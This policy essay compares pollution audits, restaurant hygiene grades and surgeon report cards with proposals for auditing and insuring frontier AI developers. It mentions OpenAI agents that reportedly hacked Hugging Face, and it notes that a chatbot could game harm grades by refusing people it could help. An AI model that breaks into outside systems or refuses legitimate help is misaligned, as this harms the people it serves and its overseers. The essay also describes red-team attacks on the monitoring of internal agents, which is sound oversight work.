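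Standard units matter too. Companies use published factors to convert methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, so a steelmaker's total can be compared with a brewer's. AI developers still often choose their own tests, tools and number of attempts. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is unusually detailed, but it measures loss on the company's own code, so a competitor's figure on different code wouldn't be comparable. Requiring every developer to run the same few tests would make results easier to compare.

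Somebody with influence over the company also has to care about the figures. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants in the Toxics Release Inventory and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and polluted less. Investors may matter too. In Yang and colleagues' study, the reduction was about 11 percentage points larger at plants whose owners were in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

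AI developers get plenty of press coverage, and some need money from public investors. But a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker, whereas people near a polluting factory know which factory it is. Economic theory gives little reason to expect customers to punish a company for harming strangers. The greenhouse gas results are somewhat encouraging, because companies cut emissions even though climate change mostly harms people who never buy from them. However, investors may welcome the same abilities that make an AI model dangerous, whereas they seldom profit from carbon dioxide itself.

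The threat of regulation is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Tomar's results suggest that companies reduced emissions partly because they expected new laws, and the water suppliers were publishing violations of standards that were already binding. The EU can now restrict access to a model, and California's officials have proposed baseline safety standards. A developer with bad published results therefore has some reason to fear stricter rules, even where the current fines are small.

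Managers must also know how to improve, a condition Downar and colleagues take from a review by Katharina Hombach and Thorsten Sellhorn. A power company can burn gas instead of coal, and a water supplier can change how it disinfects. AI developers can add filters against misuse or protect their model weights better. But nobody yet knows a dependable way to stop a highly capable model from pursuing goals its developer did not intend, so publicity can't make companies adopt one.

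Even a well-designed report can fail if it covers only part of a company. A model that a developer uses internally and never releases could be the AI equivalent of a small power plant exempt from reporting. If only public models had to meet a published standard, the developer could improve its published record by moving risky work to internal ones. California's reports on internal use are confidential, but publishing even a rough total for each company would make this shift easier to notice.

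## Trials and reanalyses of auditor pay and public grades

Many studies of environmental disclosure compared large sites with small ones, which can differ in ways other than size. A randomised trial avoids most of this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. Economists have run a good randomised trial on auditors. The best-known evidence on public grades came from a before-and-after comparison, and closer examination did not support its conclusion.

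### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm may not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories, auditors and the regulator all thought the audits unreliable despite these rules. A factory could shop for a lenient auditor, and prices were suspiciously low. A full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees (then $800) to carry out, but factories paid 24,000 on average, so an auditor who did all the work would have lost about 16,000 rupees.

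The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual arrangement, and the rest got a new one.

| | Usual terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeat 20% of the readings without warning |
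| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 40,000 or 35,000 for the others |

To check the honesty of the usual audits, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants in the comparison group. The auditors had reported only 7% of those plants over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, an auditor's reading was 29 percentage points more likely to meet the standard than an engineer's.

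Under the new terms this gap shrank to about five points. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' smoke readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The selection of more honest auditors does not fully explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms.

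About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants audited under the new terms. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

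The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had bad records and their other samples were also high.

### What the trial cannot separate

The trial introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor could also keep the higher fee and skip the work if nobody checked the readings.

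The bonus started a year after the other new terms, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants with the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but stayed flat at the other plants. This suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the rise.

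The trial is therefore good evidence for changing the whole arrangement, but weak evidence for changing only who pays. It lasted just two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant, using assumptions they call strong.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades go straight to customers, unlike Gujarat's audit reports, which went to a regulator. In January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to put in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C.

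Customers seem to have noticed the hygiene grade cards. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score before the cards were introduced. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points.

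Better scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, though. Before the cards, the scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but Jin and Leslie think it much more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. These inspectors worked for the county and did not depend on restaurants for business, so a sharp cutoff can distort grades even without that conflict of interest. Publishing the score as well as the letter would make a single point matter less.

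Later work elsewhere found similar problems. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, it found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

Jin and Leslie therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on inspectors. They estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive illnesses. Their result became a standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the hospital result in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

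### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues also believed the result at first. They had planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome in their own randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but found that admissions varied too erratically to reveal even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

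The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994. It came mainly from contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, when the outbreak was already fading. Northern California had largely escaped it, so illness had much further to fall in Los Angeles than in much of the rest of the state. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but never adopted grades.

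| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation as if the rest of southern California had introduced grades in 1998. None of those counties had changed its grading rules, but the calculation produced an "effect" about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

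They also found a mistake in the statistical model. The comparison should be:

Effect = (change in food illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

With southern California as "elsewhere" and changes measured in logarithms, this gives (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01, or almost no change. But Jin and Leslie assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food illness had fallen there by 0.19 while other digestive illness had risen by 0.09, so their model used the average, −0.05, for both. The calculation then becomes (−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27, an apparent fall of about 24%.

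The mistake mattered less in the original comparison with all of California. Correcting it reduced the estimated effect of compulsory grades from about 27% to 18% in Ho and colleagues' version of the data. When they also added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, the remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The decline had begun years before the grades,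 and southern California covers 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, the apparent effect was just as large across the region within the first three months.

The outbreak is the much better explanation. That doesn't prove grades had no effect on health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, and that sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores.

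Suppose a county expects 400 admissions a year. If admissions are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 20, and chance would rarely produce a fall of 80. If they instead come from outbreaks of 20 admissions each, with an average of 20 outbreaks a year, the standard deviation is about 89, and chance could easily produce the same fall.

New York City's grades may have done better. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared the city with the rest of the state before and after grading. The result favours grades, but a similar design misled researchers in California, and it could do so again if an outbreak or a food safety measure mainly affected either the city or the rest of the state.

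### Surgeons and their sickest patients

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better or by turning away risky patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of death and ten who each have a 15% risk. On average, 2.4 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the published death rate falls from 2.4% to 1%. But if those ten each have a 25% risk of death without surgery, average deaths among the 100 patients rise to 3.4.

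David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using records of elderly American heart patients. They followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices would not skew the results, and compared the two states with others. After the report cards, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

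Eric Peterson and colleagues, however, reported in 1998 that elderly New Yorkers had not lost access to bypass surgery, and that deaths after the operation had fallen faster in New York than nationally. Defenders of the published rates also point out that the states adjusted them for how ill each patient was. With perfect adjustment, a surgeon would gain nothing by refusing a risky patient. The dispute is therefore largely about whether doctors can see risks that the adjustment misses.

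A lower death rate among surgery patients doesn't show whether report cards improved care, because choosing healthier patients would also lower it. Dranove and colleagues' approach is therefore better suited to the question. But their data end only a few years after the report cards began, so they can't show whether hospitals later improved enough to make up for the early harm.

An AI developer graded on harmful replies could similarly improve its grade by making its chatbot refuse anyone who mentions suicide or a medical problem, including people it could have helped. AILuminate would not penalise this. A fairer test would also count the people the chatbot refused to help.

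### Labels on AI products

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested certification labels for AI in 2023, using 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Participants said a label would make them trust an AI system more and be more willing to use it, especially for high-stakes uses. But they were judging imagined products, and a label that increases trust is useful only if the certifier's assessment is accurate.

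*What's documented in AI?* reports a test closer to real behaviour. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose. The test only added documentation, so it can't show whether people would avoid a model with a bad safety grade.

Restaurant customers respond to bad grades online. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get another. But diners avoid low-scoring restaurants to protect themselves, and AI customers have less reason to avoid a model that endangers only other people.

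### Few firms, few auditors and rare disasters

Nobody could repeat the Gujarat trial on frontier developers with much hope of a clear answer. If researchers assign half of N firms to a new scheme and measure each firm once, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual level of significance is about:

2.8 × √(4 ÷ N) standard deviations

The smallest effect a trial can be expected to detect is 0.26 standard deviations with 473 firms and 1.6 with 12. In a 12-firm trial, a scheme would have to lift an average developer to about the 95th percentile before the trial could be expected to detect the effect. Even in Gujarat, the effect on pollution was only just statistically significant.

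The incentives are more likely to carry over to AI than the size of the effects. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, just as a textile plant can. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight. An auditor may also need months to understand a frontier developer, so Duflo and colleagues would probably favour assigning auditors for longer than a year.

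Random checks of AI audits would have to be more frequent, because there are so few audits. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one check, but an auditor who files two has only a 36% chance. It would make sense to recheck part of every AI audit.

The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. An outside team could similarly rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, but it couldn't recheck a judgement about the risk of catastrophe this way. Accurate reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them, so an AI regulator that rarely imposes penalties shouldn't expect the same result.

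Rare disasters are even harder to study than food poisoning. A few outbreaks misled researchers who had data on hundreds of hospital admissions a year, and AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. It is more realistic to test whether checks make developers' reports more accurate than to measure how many catastrophes they prevent. Researchers could run such a test by randomising smaller parts of a scheme, such as which test results an outside team reruns or which incident reports inspectors verify.

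## Outside auditors and insurers inside AI companies

An outsider can check a developer's reports only if the developer gives them access. People who grade Anthropic from its documents, for example, could not have noticed that its biological weapons classifiers were not running on contractors' chats. An auditor with the logs could have compared the number of chats with the number of classifier checks.

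Auditors with inside access can also test a model without its safeguards, read incident reports and ask staff whether they follow the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can rerun a sample of the company's own tests. If a developer misreported two of 40 tests, an auditor who reran eight at random would have a 36% chance of picking at least one of those two, and an auditor who reran 20 would have a 76% chance. Rerunning tests would not, however, reveal a model the developer never mentioned.

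### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how far the auditor has to believe the company.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
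| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, test logs, incident records and staff | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models, training data, staff and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
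| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | Very little, apart from evasion methods that no expert knows about | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would cheat given the chance | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can catch honest mistakes and obvious gaps, but it would probably miss an ability that only skilled testers can draw out. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence and can therefore detect sloppy work or cherry-picked results, though a determined fraud could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

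They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to account for nearly all of a developer's computing power to rule out a hidden training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its records explain 95% of their use. Over 90 days, the unexplained 5% comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The records would also have to be very hard to forge.

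The tools for this are immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets outsiders run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. AAL-3 also needs accredited auditors who can stay for years and are paid by someone other than the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

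The fees are a smaller obstacle. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of revenue. AAL-4 would be most useful for an agreement such as one between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. AAL-4 would probably also be needed to verify the joint pause that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would accept.

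### Employee-like access

Most outside evaluators still test models remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving these evaluators roughly the access of an employee who does similar work, usually at the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. The proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, because an internal agent can do harm before any public release, and remote tests reveal little about what that agent is allowed to do.

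Charnock and colleagues organise the proposal around seven design questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
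| When does it happen? | At the developer's choice, at set intervals, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Both sides agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
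| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if they fail to act |

Having evaluators work on site can protect secrets better than giving them remote access, since sensitive files need not leave the building. But evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from other projects and limiting how soon they can join a competitor.

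Evaluators who share an office with a safety team for years will understand its work better, but may find it harder to embarrass the team. Gujarat limits an auditor to three years at a factory, whereas AAL-3 depends on long engagements. Keeping the same audit organisation but rotating its staff would be a reasonable compromise.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,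 which were often unreliable.

These were useful exercises, but the access at OpenAI was much more limited than an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Much depends on the contracts, because an evaluator who can report a serious fault only to the manager responsible for it has little influence, even with good access.

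### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR needed internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

At twice the old pace of progress, an audit that would once have stayed current for six months may be out of date after three. The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, so it doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at work that needs judgement, such as choosing what to research.

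The case is good evidence for inside access. Someone grading Anthropic's August risk report from outside could have praised its detail without knowing that, as METR found, it understated the pace. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the estimate, but METR at least told them how important the missing evidence was. Charnock and colleagues want something similar in every case. The developer would be allowed to remove sensitive facts but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affect the conclusions.

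A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's work without publishing any secrets. This would be slower and more expensive, but the public would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on safety. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

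- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

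A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before deciding what the auditor should check. It might then ask the auditor to help write the standards, which would leave the auditor judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. The gap she describes is real, although she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter qualifications.

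Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can decide for themselves how much oversight they face. One company might order a three-week test of a single product and another a six-month review of the whole company, and both could truthfully say they had hired an external auditor. If each report had to state its assurance level, readers could see the difference.

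The auditors have no deadline, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months, so the first serious results are unlikely before the spring of 2027. The auditors report to a board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), a company that ignores it faces no stated consequences.

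Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The record of earlier voluntary promises supports the second view. Still, if six companies hired auditors, the profession would gain work and experience it badly needs before any law can require more.

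### Three bills and a private regulator

Three serious proposals in Congress would make outside checks compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who verifies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
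| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Requires a licence before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Requires models to meet government standards and covers internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose, but its assessors are government officials. Government evaluators don't risk losing a client over their findings, and they work for the body that can act on those findings. But they may be hard to recruit when developers pay far more. Independent organisations could hire more freely, but their value would depend on who accredits them and who pays them.

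The SAFE bill also has the widest reach. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and developers would be liable for some unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic's recent pace continued, its models would by then have made as much progress as they previously made in about three years.

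A private regulator for the whole industry would fall between the accord and these bills. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit funded by brokers' fees that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. But FINRA is very different from a voluntary association, because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules.

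An AI version of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, could pay enough to attract experts and could update its rules faster than Congress can pass laws. Its main weakness would be having so few members. FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget or the market, but an AI regulator with six large members might hesitate to punish any of them. It could also miss problems outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he ran his fraud through an advisory business that they had little authority to examine.

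Brundage and colleagues instead propose a body to regulate the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A similar non-profit for AI would write standards for the government to approve and could bar auditors who do poor work. It would have less direct power over developers, but they would have a harder time finding a lenient auditor. The two proposals are compatible.

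### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers usually choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms in confidence. The best reason to keep this arrangement is that few people can assess a frontier model, and the developer knows which skills the job needs. It also requires no new law. But even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. METR relies mainly on donations instead of fees, but it still needs developers to invite it.

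Financial auditors limit this pressure by capping the share of their fees that comes from any one client, usually at 10% or 15%. An auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher cap, although that would weaken the protection.

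Under a pooled levy, every developer would pay into a fund, and an independent body would use it to hire the auditors. No developer could then reward or punish its own auditor, but the industry would still bear the cost. The levy has to be compulsory, and developers must not control the fund. Otherwise a developer that disliked a report could stop paying, or developers could together keep the standards low.

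Insurers could choose the auditors and add the cost to the premium. They have an unusually good reason to want accurate audits, because they can lose money if an audit misses a danger. However, they care only about the losses they cover. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 a year to the insurer, so the insurer might not require it.

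The government could also assign auditors, preferably at random from an approved list. This option has the best evidence behind it, since random assignment was part of the package of reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But those auditors all took much the same measurements, whereas a random draw among AI auditors could assign a question about biological weapons to a software specialist. Officials might also favour or punish a company for political reasons through their choice of auditor. Drawing at random from auditors qualified for the task would reduce both problems, if there were enough of them.

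A compulsory levy combined with random assignment of auditors looks best, because the developer would neither choose its auditor nor control the fee, but this isn't available yet. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to companies paying their auditors, but under the accord the companies are to hire their own auditors by then. Until that changes, companies could at least publish the terms of each contract and any other business they do with the auditor.

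### How an insurer would price a developer

An insurer's premium has to cover expected claims, running costs and a return on the money it keeps ready for a bad year. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover and has a 1% chance each year of a claim that uses all of it. Expected claims are $5 million a year. If the insurer can't spread the risk over many similar policies, it must keep almost all of the $500 million available. An 8% return on that money adds another $40 million a year, so the premium would be at least nine times the expected claims.

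A good audit can lower the price of insurance. If it convinces the insurer that the chance of a claim is 0.5%, expected claims fall by $2.5 million, which would pay for an AAL-2 audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate. The insurer can also refuse cover until the developer fixes a fault, without waiting for a new law.

Many insurers would rather not cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of a loss. If the true chance in the example could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, expected claims could be anywhere from $1 million to $25 million. Losses may also occur together, as mortgage defaults did, because a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders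 on the same day.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on such exclusions quickly, whichever way they decide, so companies know whether they are covered. They also want government contracts to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and would probably gain from that requirement. The proposal may still be sensible, since a developer without cover may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

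Insurance for everyday failures is further along. Desai describes a joint offering from the AI Underwriting Company and the American accountants' professional body that combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent small claims, such as those over an agent giving customers wrong refunds, would soon show whether the certificates predict everyday failures, but would show much less about whether they predict catastrophes.

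### A mutual owned by the developers

If commercial insurers refuse to cover frontier developers, the developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American power companies founded one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to demand inspections and reject careless applicants. AI developers would also understand each other's technology far better than an ordinary insurer could.

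But they would be poor at spreading the risk. A mutual with six members depends on those members not failing together, and the same jailbreak might work on several of their models. The members also compete fiercely, so they would want independent inspectors who kept each company's information from its rivals.

The nuclear mutual mostly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant. American law makes reactor operators share the cost of harm to outsiders through a separate scheme worth about $16 billion, and limits their liability beyond that. Six AI developers would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion to match that scheme, and a blackout that cost $100 billion would still exceed the total about six times.

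The rest would most likely fall on the victims or the government. Cristian Trout, one of the two co-authors at the AI Underwriting Company, proposed in 2024 that the government formally insure the risks that are too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee based on how dangerous their work is. Commercial insurers would benefit if the government took over the largest losses, but so would victims who might otherwise get nothing. Trout would base the fee on surveys of experts, including the developers, and would reward honest answers. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes still differ so widely that the fee could easily be several times too high or too low.
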